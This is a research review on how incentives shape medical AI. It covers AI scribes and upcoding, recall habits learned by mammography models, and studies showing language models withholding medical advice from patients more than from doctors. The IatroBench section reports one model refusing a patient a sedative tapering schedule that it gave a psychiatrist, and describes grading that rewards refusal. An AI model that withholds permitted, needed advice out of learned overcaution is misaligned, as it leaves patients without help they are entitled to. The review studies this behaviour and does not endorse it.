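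When diagnoses of mild anaemia after a birth triple but treatment doesn't change, the cause could be upcoding or more careful recording, since the condition is common and may need little treatment. A rise in coding also doesn't show that AI was responsible, because hospitals have long used ordinary software to remind doctors to add diagnoses.

### Fuller notes, copied notes or a tuned product

One explanation for the higher bills is that scribes record work that doctors used to leave out. In Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes*, a representative of Riverside Health in Virginia says clinicians often write notes from memory long after the appointment and don't bill for what they forget. Dai and colleagues report that after Riverside adopted a scribe, the number of diagnoses per visit that count towards risk adjustment rose by 14%.

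Doctors may also have deliberately chosen billing codes that were too low. In TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*, Trilliant Health's research chief suggests that some feared prosecution under the False Claims Act, which punishes overbilling the government. If so, notes written before AI scribes already reflected a habit caused by fear of the law, and the scribes are removing it.

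Another explanation is that the model behind the scribe learned from billing-oriented notes and now writes similar ones. A habit learned this way would carry over to other countries, but it doesn't explain the increase well. A model that imitates doctors' notes should produce notes that support about the same bills as the originals. Bills would rise only for doctors who had coded less heavily than those in the training data, and would fall for doctors who had coded more heavily. Researchers could check for this in data like UCSF's by comparing how bills changed for doctors with high and low billing before they adopted the scribe.

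The third explanation is that companies design scribes to raise revenue. Free scribes have made plain transcription cheap, so vendors compete on what they do with the transcript. Dai and colleagues quote one vendor's announcement that its platform "drives revenue-cycle performance". Advisory Board (2026) notes that scribes often suggest codes a doctor might not have included.

The explanations predict different things.

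| | Fuller capture | Copied notes | Tuned product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills of doctors who already coded heavily | Little change | Fall | Rise |
| Note compared with a recording of the visit | Matches | Includes stock phrases nobody said | Makes the visit sound more complex |
| Effect of switching off the coding features | Small | Small | Bills fall |

More than one explanation may be true, and a tuned product could raise bills just by reminding doctors of real diagnoses. The most useful test would have independent coders grade a sample of visits from the recordings alone, then compare their grades with the bills. Dai and colleagues recommend random audits of signed notes against the audio. The billing studies above made no such comparison, and Holmgren and colleagues call for further research on whether the extra billing reflects more care, more accurate coding or upcoding.

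### Insurers against hospitals

PwC, a consultancy, asked actuaries what was driving medical costs. Nearly 70% put AI documentation and coding tools among their top three causes, and about one in five ranked them first, according to the trade outlet DHI. Insurers have begun to respond. In October 2025, Cigna started paying for many level 4 and 5 visits at one level lower unless the documentation clearly supports the higher level. The policy gives doctors another reason to write long notes, which AI scribes can easily produce.

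The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) instead attributes the rise to sicker patients. The population is ageing, chronic disease is more common, and hospitals now treat many patients with simpler conditions as outpatients. The association adds that the law requires hospitals to code properly. These trends may explain much of the national rise over several years, but they explain the UCSF result poorly, because Holmgren and colleagues compared doctors in the same organisation over the same weeks and adjusted for patients' recorded illnesses.

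The two sides may disagree less in private. Caroline Pearson, who runs the Peterson Health Technology Institute, told Advisory Board that investors, insurers and providers had all said it was "quite clear scribes are increasing coding intensity". They can still disagree about whether the higher codes are deserved. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, concludes that the tools' accuracy may be difficult to verify and that their effect on spending is uncertain.

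Stricter audits could lead hospitals to turn away harder patients. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulated hospitals that can raise their income by upcoding or by choosing easier patients. When audits stopped the upcoding, selection of easy patients more than doubled. The researchers programmed the hospitals to respond to money in this way, so the simulation shows how the risk could arise but not how large it is. Even so, an insurer that audits scribes should also watch which patients hospitals turn away.

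### Under a fixed budget

An English general practice gets most of its income based on the patients on its list, so a note that makes one visit look complicated usually earns it no extra money, and someone still has to read the note.

Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, evaluated a pilot of such a scribe in the National Health Service (NHS) in the English Midlands. They interviewed 45 people, including doctors, secretaries, managers and vendors, and observed 16 hours of consultations. Many clinicians spent a lot of time deleting irrelevant detail from the scribe's summaries and adding what it had missed, such as drug doses. One general practitioner needed five minutes to read the scribe's summary of the last consultation, but only 20 seconds to read their own brief notes. No participant supported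 a full roll-out of the integrated system at that stage, though most were cautiously hopeful about its future.

Other British results are more favourable. Cresswell and colleagues cite a study across several sites in which scribes shortened consultations from 18.4 to 16.9 minutes. At the general practitioner's estimate of four minutes and 40 seconds of extra reading, that saving of a minute and a half disappears once doctors reread about one note in three. One doctor's estimate is weak evidence, but it shows why a trial should count the next reader's time as well as the writer's.

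The pilot doesn't show that training on American notes made the scribe wordy. A tool that writes down most of a consultation will produce long notes wherever its training data came from. Some of the doctors also liked the detail because it would protect them if a patient complained, so American billing isn't the only reason to want a long note. To isolate the effect of training, researchers could fine-tune one model on American notes and another on British ones, give both the same recorded consultations, and time general practitioners as they look for the important facts in each model's notes.

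The NHS also has payment rules. Practices earn rewards under the Quality and Outcomes Framework, and staff in the pilot worried that the scribe might not use the terms needed to claim them. Dai and colleagues expect weaker effects in England than in the United States, because less money may depend on the coding.

When a fixed budget is divided according to recorded illness, a clinic that records more diagnoses takes money from the others. Suppose two clinics with equally sick patients share £10 million in proportion to the diagnoses they record, and each records 3.0 per visit. One then buys scribe software and starts recording 4.1, as happened in a Texas cancer practice that Dai and colleagues describe. Its share grows to about £5.8 million, and the other clinic loses nearly £800,000 even though its patients haven't changed. If the second clinic buys the software and also reaches 4.1, each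 gets £5 million again, but both now have to pay for the software.

A model that scores patients' needs can cause a similar problem when it is used in another country. If it was trained on American records, where doctors have reason to list every diagnosis, it may treat a brief British record as a sign of good health. It would then favour British practices that keep more detailed records over those that write less. An NHS body could check for this by measuring blood pressure and blood sugar in a random sample of patients from each practice and comparing the results with the model's scores. The sample has to be random because the measurements already in the records come from patients who saw a doctor.

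## Breast screening under American and European recall practice

American radiologists recall about twice as many women for further tests after a screening mammogram (a breast X-ray) as British radiologists do, yet both find similar numbers of cancers. A model trained to predict whom radiologists recalled should therefore recall more women if it learned from American decisions than from British ones. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction by training one model on each country's recall decisions and comparing them. Training on confirmed cancers instead avoids most of the effect of local recall habits, though doctors' decisions still affect which cancers enter the records.

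### Why American radiologists recall more women

The best-known comparison, led by the radiologist Rebecca Smith-Bindman, covers 5.5 million mammograms from the late 1990s (UCSF, *US doctors perform more than twice as many surgical biopsies*, 2003). American doctors recalled women twice as often as British doctors and performed two to three times as many open surgical biopsies. Among women aged 50 to 54 having their first mammogram, a large American programme recalled 14.4% and the British programme 7.6% (Tanner, CBS News).

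Comparisons with other countries show wider gaps in recall rates. AuntMinnieEurope's *Study finds higher breast recall rates in US vs Denmark* gives first-screen recall rates of 17.6% in the United States and 3% to 4% in two Danish programmes, although women in both countries had about the same chance of having a symptomless cancer detected. *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* cites recall rates ranging from 1.4% in the Netherlands to 15% in the United States.

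Smith-Bindman's team also projected that 40% to 50% of American women would have at least one false alarm in ten years of screening, compared with 15% in England. Much of that gap could come from how often women are screened. Britain invites them every three years, while American women usually go every year or two. If radiologists in both countries raised a false alarm at 5% of screens, a woman with three screens would have a 14% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95³), and a woman with ten would have a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰). First mammograms are better evidence of radiologists' habits because screening frequency can't affect them in this way.

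The researchers suggested that American radiologists recall women out of caution, to avoid lawsuits over missed cancers. That would make the habit a response to incentives, but the researchers also pointed to a difference in experience. American radiologists had to read only 480 mammograms a year to meet the quality standard, while British radiologists had to read at least 5,000. A radiologist who recalls too many women because she has read too few mammograms would do so even if nobody could sue her.

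British radiologists also have targets. According to *Breast screening mammograms* (Sever, Pietrosanu and colleagues, 2014), the national programme recommends recalling fewer than 7% of women at first screens and fewer than 5% at later ones. These targets don't determine the actual rates, since the radiologists in the study recalled 9.1% at first screens and 3.6% at later ones. But Tanner reports that British doctors who fall below a minimum standard face extra scrutiny, which gives them a personal reason to avoid both needless recalls and missed cancers. The British rate therefore doesn't show what radiologists would do if they had nothing to gain or lose.

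Double reading may also affect recall rates. In European programmes two radiologists normally read each mammogram, while in the United States one usually does. A second reader could raise the recall rate by spotting more possible abnormalities, or lower it by persuading a colleague not to recall a woman. In the ordinary double-reading group of a recent Swedish trial, radiologists sent 1,958 mammograms to a joint meeting and recalled 1,027 women, so at least 931 of those discussions ended without a recall.

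The longer British screening interval should instead lead to more recalls, because a missed cancer has up to three years to grow before the next mammogram. Researchers could isolate the effect of liability by comparing recall rates before and after American states changed their malpractice laws, since reading requirements and screening intervals would stay much the same.

### Training on recalls or on cancers

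In this invented example, 10,000 women in the United States and 10,000 in Britain have matching sets of mammograms. American radiologists recall every woman whose image shows a suspicious mark, while British radiologists recall only those with a clear one. The last three columns show the probability of recall predicted by the first two models and the probability of cancer predicted by the third.

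| Image | Women | Cancers | Model of American recalls | Model of British recalls | Model of cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mark | 500 | 50 | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Faint mark | 500 | 5 | 100% | 0% | 1% |
| No mark | 9,000 | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0.06% |

If a British clinic installed the model trained on American recalls, its recall rate would double from 5% to 10%. For every 10,000 women screened, it would find five more cancers and raise 495 more false alarms. Installing the British model in an American clinic would have the opposite effect.

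The model trained on cancers gives the same probabilities in both countries, provided the records contain every cancer. Each clinic can then choose its own threshold for recall. At 0.5% it would recall every woman with a mark, and at 5% only those with clear marks.

Changing the threshold doesn't fix a model trained on recalls. The American version gives clear and faint marks the same score, 100%, so no threshold can separate them. Real radiologists disagree about faint marks, so training on their decisions would produce some difference in scores between the two groups, but the model would still rank women by how many radiologists would recall them.

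### A British-trained model on American women

In *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues (2020) tested a Google system trained on outcomes. They counted a woman as having cancer if a biopsy confirmed it within 39 months of the mammogram in Britain, or 27 months in the United States. These periods run slightly past the next scheduled screen, so they include many cancers that the original radiologists missed.

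On American mammograms, the system's false positive rate was 5.7 percentage points lower than the original radiologists', and its false negative rate was 9.4 points lower. A version trained only on British data and tested on the same American women also had lower error rates than the radiologists, by 3.5 points for false positives and 8.1 points for false negatives. A different threshold can't explain this, because moving a threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

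The British-trained version did slightly worse than the main one. Differences in equipment, in the women or in the British records could each explain this. The American mammograms came from a single academic medical centre. McKinney and colleagues' result shows that a model trained on outcomes can transfer from Britain to the United States. They didn't train a model on recall decisions, so the result doesn't show that one would transfer less well. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), a later collaboration between Google and NHS hospitals, includes prospective feasibility studies.

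### Cancers that nobody looked for

A biopsy result is a much better label than a billing code or a patient's costs, but doctors mostly take biopsies from women they have recalled. In the example, British radiologists recall nobody with a faint mark. If the database covered only the screening visit and the tests that followed it, it would contain none of the five cancers behind those marks. A model trained on it would estimate the cancer risk from a faint mark at 0%, and so would learn the British habit even though none of its labels were recall decisions.

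Following the women for several years solves part of this problem, because a growing cancer eventually causes symptoms or shows up at a later screen. It doesn't help with cancers that grow so slowly they would never have caused harm. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis.

Suppose two of the five cancers behind faint marks are harmless and the marks never change. American radiologists find all five, so a model trained on American records estimates the risk at 1%. British records contain only the three that grew, even after lifelong follow-up, so a model trained on them estimates the risk at 0.6%. The British figure is arguably more useful because it leaves out the harmless cancers, but the British patients with the other three were diagnosed later. Neither set of records shows which of the five needed treatment at the time of the mammogram.

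Researchers could narrow the gap by comparing women whose mammograms happened to go to strict or lenient radiologists, much as the heart-attack study compared hospital shifts. Developers could also give aggressive tumours more weight than slow-growing ones in training. Using breast cancer deaths as the outcome would better match the purpose of screening, but deaths take many years to accumulate and depend heavily on treatment.

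### The Swedish trial

The strongest evidence on AI in screening comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women, described by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. In the other, a system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read each mammogram that scored 10, and one read each of the others.

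The recall figures come from an earlier report on the same trial, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

| | With AI | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screens, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
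| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI group had 83 more recalls and 76 more cancers detected, so almost all the extra recalls were worthwhile. Radiologists also did 44% less reading. Detection can evidently improve considerably without recall rates rising close to American levels.

Radiologists made every final decision, and they kept their Swedish habits. The software flagged about 1% of mammograms as extra-high risk. Radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. Radiologists used to recalling 10% of women might have recalled most of the flagged women, so the trial can't show what the same software would do in the United States. Hernström and colleagues list Sweden's low recall rate as a limit on how far their results generalise.

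The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% could also partly reflect overdiagnosis. The figure is the percentage of cancers found at screening, out of all those found at screening or appearing before the next screen, so each overdiagnosed cancer found at screening raises it. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer between screens (roughly 82 against 93), and this smaller difference could be due to chance.

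Most of the other extra cancers may have been found a round early, which is the aim of screening. Some might never have caused harm, and the evidence on this is mixed. AI support led to 21 more diagnoses of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts, and none of the increase was in the lowest grade, the kind most likely to be harmless. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade. The next round of screening should help to resolve this. If the AI group's extra cancers were early finds, the other group should have more cancers in that round.

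### Changing the threshold

In an ordinary classifier the threshold is a single number, which a hospital can change without retraining the model. The threshold rule for testing shows how to choose it. If a missed cancer is *r* times as bad as a needless recall, the clinic should recall a woman when her chance of cancer is above

1/(1 + r)

In the example, recalling women with faint marks is worthwhile only if a missed cancer is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm. People can reasonably disagree about that, and some women would accept 99 false alarms to find one cancer. An American hospital could also lower its threshold because it fears lawsuits, but the allowance for lawsuits would then be a number that patients and regulators could see and dispute, instead of a habit hidden in the training data.

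A threshold chosen in one country can have a different effect in another. Transpara's makers calibrated it to give each of its ten scores to about a tenth of mammograms, but only 7.2% of those in the Swedish trial scored 10. The same image can also indicate a different risk of cancer. Cancers have three years to build up between British screens, but only one between annual American screens. If detectable cancers are three times as common at a British screen, an image that indicates a 3% risk there indicates about a 1% risk at an American one.

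A hospital should therefore check the model's probabilities against its own patients' outcomes before setting a threshold. This takes a lot of data, because at six cancers per 1,000 women, 10,000 mammograms contain only 60 cancers. That is enough to check the average risk but not the risk at each score.

LLMs are harder to adjust, because the user usually has to describe in words how serious each kind of error is. In the diabetes experiment by Liu and colleagues, all four models leaned towards "high risk" when the prompt left this out, giving that answer for 51% to 72% of the women in the dataset who did not have diabetes.

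The researchers then stated that a missed case was either twice or 20 times as bad as a false alarm. By the formula above, going from twice to 20 times should lower the threshold from 33% to about 5% and make "high risk" more likely. Describing false alarms as worse should do the opposite. Two of the 12 combinations passed, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, each with the original wording.

Both failed when the researchers reworded the sentence. When the prompt said a missed diagnosis was some number of times "more serious than an unnecessary alert", the Qwen model became less likely to answer "high risk" as the number rose. In eight of the ten failures, the models mainly reacted to the larger number in the same way, whichever error it described. Even the two successes are limited, because Liu and colleagues tested whether the answers moved in the right direction and order, not whether they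 moved far enough.

These older models answered without reasoning first, so current systems may well do better. A hospital could avoid the problem by asking an LLM for a probability and applying the threshold in ordinary software, as long as somebody has checked those probabilities against outcomes.

### Does local data solve the problem?

Article 10(4) of the EU's AI Act (reproduced in full in AGORA, an archive of AI laws) covers the data used to train and test AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The data must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as the system's purpose requires. The European Commission's *Article 42* adds that a system trained and tested on data reflecting that setting is presumed to meet this requirement.

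Article 10(4) doesn't apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026. Under the new text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the requirement takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Medical devices belong to the second group, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, so the later date should cover most screening software. A model already on the market when the rules take effect doesn't have to comply until its maker significantly changes the design.

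Training on local data helps software account for real differences between places, such as the make of the X-ray machines, the density of women's breasts and the interval between screens. But if the labels are radiologists' decisions, the software also learns local habits. A developer who trained software for use in Ireland on Irish radiologists' recall decisions would seem to satisfy Article 42 as written. The developer could even argue that the radiologists' habits are part of the "behavioural" setting.

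*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that Ireland's recall rate at first screens rose from about 5.5% in 2000 to 10% in 2019. A model trained on Irish records from 2019 would recall many more women than one trained on records from 2000, so it isn't obvious which rate to treat as the Irish habit.

The presumption covers only Article 10(4), so regulators still have some room to question developers. Another part of Article 10 requires developers to state what their data are supposed to measure. A regulator could use that requirement to ask whether the labels record recalls or cancers, how long anyone followed the women who were not recalled, and who chose the threshold.

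When AI is trained on outcome labels, foreign data may be better than local data for some purposes. Swedish mammograms best represent Swedish machines and Swedish women, but Swedish radiologists recall only about 2% of women, so their records contain few biopsies of faint marks. American records contain many more because American radiologists recall so many women who turn out to be healthy.

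## Caution that language models learn from their own grading

A chatbot can become defensive without copying any doctor. If developers penalise harmful statements in post-training but rarely penalise harmful omissions, a model scores highest by withholding advice. Two studies from 2026 found that models give doctors more information than they give patients about the same problem, which fits this explanation. But neither study observed or changed how developers grade answers, so the cause remains unproven.

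### How grading can produce caution

Suppose that in post-training a helpful answer earns 1 point, a dangerous one loses 9, and sending the user to a doctor earns 0.2 (invented figures). If an answer has probability *q* of being dangerous, giving it earns (1 − q) − 9q on average. The model does better by answering only when

1 − 10q > 0.2, which gives q < 8%

Suppose the graders think that instructions for coming off a drug are dangerous 5% of the time when a doctor asks and 10% of the time when a patient asks. The model will learn to answer the doctor and refuse the patient. The penalty for a dangerous answer affects the model much as liability affects a doctor, except that the developer sets it. If the developer instead scored a referral at −0.5 whenever it left the patient without help, the threshold for refusing would rise to 15% and the model would answer both.

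Some published tests favour cautious answers. In *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations* (2026), each extra hedging phrase in an answer was associated with a safety score about 2.4 points higher on a scale from 0 to 15. Answers that hedge may be safer, but a developer who trained a model to raise this score could end up with one that hedges more but is no safer.

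Graders may also favour silence for reasons unrelated to law. People tend to judge a harmful act as worse than an equally harmful failure to act, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. *OMIT the Action* (2026) cites earlier work in which LLMs showed this bias more strongly than people did, although that work used only 13 pairs of scenarios. A model could learn omission bias from ordinary text or from graders who share it.

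### IatroBench

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on harmful silence. Gringras, a doctor at Harvard's school of public health, wrote 60 clinical scenarios and registered eight predictions before collecting the main data. Six models each answered every scenario ten times, giving 3,600 responses. Each response could receive separate scores for harm from what it said (0 to 3) and harm from what it left out (0 to 4).

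In six of the scenarios, caution was the right response. In the others, safety training would probably discourage the medically correct answer, and Gringras kept only scenarios that had triggered caution in at least four models during pilot runs. The results therefore don't show how often models withhold advice in ordinary use.

Forty-four scenarios form 22 pairs, each posing the same problem once as a patient and once as a doctor. In one pair, a patient has spent years on a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly. Their psychiatrist has retired, the family doctor won't prescribe the drug, and the pills will run out before the next appointment. When the patient asked, Claude Opus 4.6 refused in all five graded answers to give a schedule for reducing the dose. It did warn against stopping suddenly, list danger signs and suggest ways to get a temporary prescription. When a psychiatrist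 asked, it gave a plan all five times, but warned that the remaining supply was too small for a safe reduction. The average omission score was 2.0 for answers to the patient and 0.2 for answers to the psychiatrist.

These scores come from Gringras's structured evaluation, in which Claude Opus 4.6 checked answers against a list of six to eight key steps for each scenario. The table shows how much higher the omission score was for patients, and how many more of the key steps the models gave to doctors. Some steps, like giving the schedule, conflict with safety training, while others, like warning against stopping suddenly, don't.

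| Model, from least to most safety training (Gringras's ranking) | Gap in omission score | Extra steps for doctors, where safety training conflicts | Extra steps for doctors, no conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.38 | 19.4 points | 2.1 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +0.37 | 18.1 points | 0.3 points |
| Mistral Large | +0.18 | 8.6 points | −3.7 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.31 | 3.8 points | −0.7 points |
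| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.65 | 16.2 points | 12.1 points |
| All five | +0.38 | 13.1 points | 1.7 points |

The overall gap of +0.38 is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.003). The 13.1-point difference is better evidence of selective withholding, because a general tendency to write fuller answers for doctors should also have raised the figures in the last column. But that difference is based on only eight of the pairs, and when Gringras treated each pair as a single observation, the contrast between the two kinds of step was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.07).

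The sixth model, GPT-5.2, is missing from the table because it returned blank answers to a third of the doctors' prompts but none of the patients'. Nearly all the blanks had used the full output limit, so the model may have run out of room before writing anything. Excluding the blanks, its gap was +0.41.

### How much the gap shows

Opus graded its own answers, and other graders found a much smaller gap in them. Gemini 3 Flash, which Gringras calls the primary judge, scored all the responses and found a gap of +0.22 overall (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.36) but only +0.06 for Opus. Most of the overall gap came from Llama 4, at +0.83. Llama's answers to doctors were also poor, so its gap may reflect competence more than caution. Two other judges, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, found gaps of +0.16 and +0.07 in smaller samples, which were too small to rule out a gap of zero.

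The scorers also disagreed about what counts as a harmful omission. Among the answers both had read, the structured evaluation found some harm by omission in 551, and the primary judge found none in 477 of those. The judge's rubric capped the score at 1 for any answer that offered one workable step, such as going to an emergency department. Two doctors, one of them Gringras, scored 100 answers with the same rubric and agreed with the judge about as well as they agreed with each other. This suggests that the judge applied the rubric properly, but not that the rubric is right. In the sedative case, the patient hadn't ruled out the emergency department, and no guideline validates the short schedule in Gringras's reference answer, so a reader could reasonably think the refusal did little harm.

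Besides who is asking, the paired prompts differ in wording and tone, and every pair differs in at least one clinical detail. The doctor's version also implies that someone will supervise the treatment. The gap therefore measures the combined effect of all these differences.

Gringras predicted that models with more safety training would show larger gaps, but found almost no correlation (0.10). With five models, only a correlation above 0.9 would be statistically significant, so this is weak evidence against the prediction. The key steps give another reason to doubt the prediction. Subtracting the table's last column from the one before it leaves 17 or 18 points for Llama and DeepSeek, which Gringras ranked as having the least safety training, but only 4 or 5 for Gemini and Opus. We would expect the opposite if heavier safety training caused selective withholding. However, Gringras based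 the ranking on public information, which may be a poor guide to how each company grades medical answers.

Gringras compares the models' behaviour to defensive medicine, citing the survey of Pennsylvania doctors. The analogy is between two lopsided sets of incentives, and IatroBench contains no evidence that the models learned their caution from doctors. The behaviour also differs, because defensive doctors mostly order more tests, while these models gave less information.

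### Other matched prompts

A larger study found a similar pattern in mental health. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 cases in the voices of a clinician, a relative and the person affected, and collected 35,055 answers from 41 models. The models advised consulting a professional in 95% of answers to relatives and patients and 66% of answers to clinicians.

When asked an open question about binge-eating disorder, the models recommended lisdexamfetamine, the only drug approved for it in the United States, in 92% of answers to clinicians and 18% of answers to patients. When patients asked specifically about medication, the figure rose to 79%. The gap between clinicians and patients may have little to do with who was asking, because the clinicians' prompts always named the diagnosis and most of the patients' prompts didn't. Flathers and colleagues set no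 standard for a correct answer, so their results don't show that patients were worse off.

Plain wording alone may lead to less complete answers. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked five models 60 low-risk medical questions in English and Chinese, worded to suggest more or less medical knowledge. The models almost never deflected a question or added a disclaimer, but they left more out when the wording suggested less knowledge. This looks more like matching the user's style than caution. Style matching could explain why Opus gave doctors more of both kinds of step in IatroBench, but not why DeepSeek gave them more only of the steps that conflicted with safety training.

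Some omissions are simply incomplete work. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested AI advice to doctors and found that omissions accounted for most of the potential harm there too.

### Telling copied caution from graded caution

A *base model* has learned from text but hasn't yet gone through post-training. If a model copied its caution from doctors' writing, the base model should already show it, but if the caution came from grading, it should appear only after post-training. Nobody seems to have compared models before and after post-training for medical omissions, but researchers have done so for other behaviour.

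The closest example is *The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025), which asked 26 models survey questions about values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. Base models rarely refused to answer. One version of OLMo, a model whose developers publish its intermediate stages, refused 9% of the most sensitive questions after training on example answers, 19% after training on preferences between answers, and 36% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The answers it did give were no less accurate at the end. Across the models, the probabilities of possible answers just before a refusal were closer to real survey results than the answers given freely, so training seems to have blocked the knowledge rather than erased it. Similarly, *Instructed to Bias* (2023) found little cognitive bias in several older base models and much more in their fine-tuned versions.

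However, a base model may have a habit that it rarely shows. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that when researchers started a base model's answer with an apology, the model went on to refuse both unsafe requests and harmless ones, such as how to stop a computer program. The base model had already learned how to refuse, so post-training may only make a copied habit more common. Even caution that first appears in post-training could come from doctors, if they graded the answers.

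Researchers could avoid the first problem by changing only the grading. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares a suitable pair of OpenAI models with the same architecture, pretraining text and amount of safety training. One learned to refuse unsafe requests, and the other learned to give whatever help was safe. Running both on IatroBench would show whether the style of safety training changes the gap between patients and doctors. Outsiders can't do this with most released models because developers don't disclose the safety data and procedures behind them, as *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) points out about the models it studied.

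Another test is to name different countries in the prompt. IatroBench was not designed to do this, and Flathers and colleagues named no country and wrote in American English. The models they tested cited the American drug regulator in 20% of answers and other countries' regulators in fewer than 0.1%. This fits a warning in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) that models trained mostly on American medical text may default to American conventions. Comparing languages cannot replace this test, because a question in English could come from almost anywhere. Xu and colleagues found that the effect of switching between English and Chinese varied by model.

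As with defensive testing, we would learn much only if the amount a model withheld differed between countries. A model that withheld the same amount everywhere could be responding to a fixed penalty in the grading or repeating a habit copied from doctors who never mention the law.

The most informative experiment would vary both the training notes and the grading. Researchers could train one base model on notes by doctors whose patients can sue and another on notes by doctors whose patients can't, perhaps from American military hospitals. They could then train two copies of each, penalising harmful omissions in only one. If the gap between patients and doctors depended on the notes, the models would have inherited it, whereas if it depended on the penalty, the grading would be responsible. No published study seems to have done this.

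### The decline of medical disclaimers

Medical disclaimers show how quickly a cautious habit can change. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025 and counted explicit statements that the model was not qualified to give medical advice.

| Year of the models | Answers with a disclaimer |
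|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and advice to see a doctor didn't count as a disclaimer. Even so, doctors' writing can't have changed enough in three years to explain a fall to almost zero. Changes in how developers train models are a much more likely cause, but the developers may not have intended the result. If users prefer answers without disclaimers, training on their ratings would remove the disclaimers. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause, because companies don't publish these training details.

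In 2026, Flathers and colleagues found disclaimers in 11% of answers. Rates from different studies aren't comparable, so this doesn't mean that disclaimers have come back. Sharma and colleagues found disclaimers in 81% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers about mental health, while Flathers and colleagues found them in 12% of its answers to patients. Rates also vary with the type of task. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of back pain, found disclaimers in 83% of answers to text questions and 28% of answers to questions with images.

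Comparisons within one study are safer, and they show large differences between models from the same company. In the data from Flathers and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus included a disclaimer in 91% of its answers to patients, while its later Qwen 3.8 Max did so in 4%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro included one in 62%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 1%. These models presumably all learned from much the same medical writing, so the differences probably come from post-training. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* likewise found that refusals to recommend a remedy were more closely related to changes to the chatbots than to the complaint.

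Answers can be cautious without a disclaimer. In the same 2026 data, 85% of answers still advised seeing a professional. That advice is not always boilerplate, since *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* found that nearly all answers to the most urgent questions contained an explicit referral.

### The developer's own liability

Developers' own legal risks can affect patients in other countries. In June 2025, a hospital in Sichuan, China, gave a randomly chosen half of the patients booking with certain doctors access to a chatbot before their appointments. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, found that the chatbot recommended tests without any caution in 94.5% of the replies that mentioned them, but added a warning 88% of the time when it mentioned antibiotics.

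The patients' care changed in the same direction. Offering patients the chatbot raised the share of visits with a test by 2.7 percentage points, from about 23%, and lowered the share with a prescription by 4.6 points, from about 87%. Only 17% of these patients used it, so the effect on users was probably several times larger.

Chen and colleagues attribute the chatbot's advice to developers' fear of liability. A bad drug recommendation could get the developer sued, while patients and insurers pay for a needless test. OpenAI's published guidelines at the time listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among their aims. But the experiment didn't test where the advice came from.

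The researchers also gave the patients' opening messages to six other models. When they mentioned tests, all six recommended them without caution 92% to 99% of the time. For drugs, the range was 10% to 56%, which suggests that developers' choices determine how strongly a model warns about drugs. We can learn less from the agreement on tests, because it could come from incentives that all developers share, from medical writing that all the models learned from, or from the fact that, for someone nobody has examined, suggesting a test is usually safer than suggesting a drug.

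If Chen and colleagues are right, the advice a language model gives a patient in Sichuan is shaped by the lawsuits a technology company fears, regardless of the rules for Chinese doctors. Training the model on more Chinese medical records might not change this, because the same grading would make the model cautious again.

### Which caution to remove

Withholding some details from patients is reasonable if they can see a doctor who will supervise the treatment. Gringras argues that the patients in IatroBench often can't, so without the model's advice they may get none. But a model can't check whether a patient really can't see a doctor, or whether someone who claims to be a psychiatrist is one. Flathers and colleagues add that guessing a user's background from their writing is easy to exploit and could be unfair.

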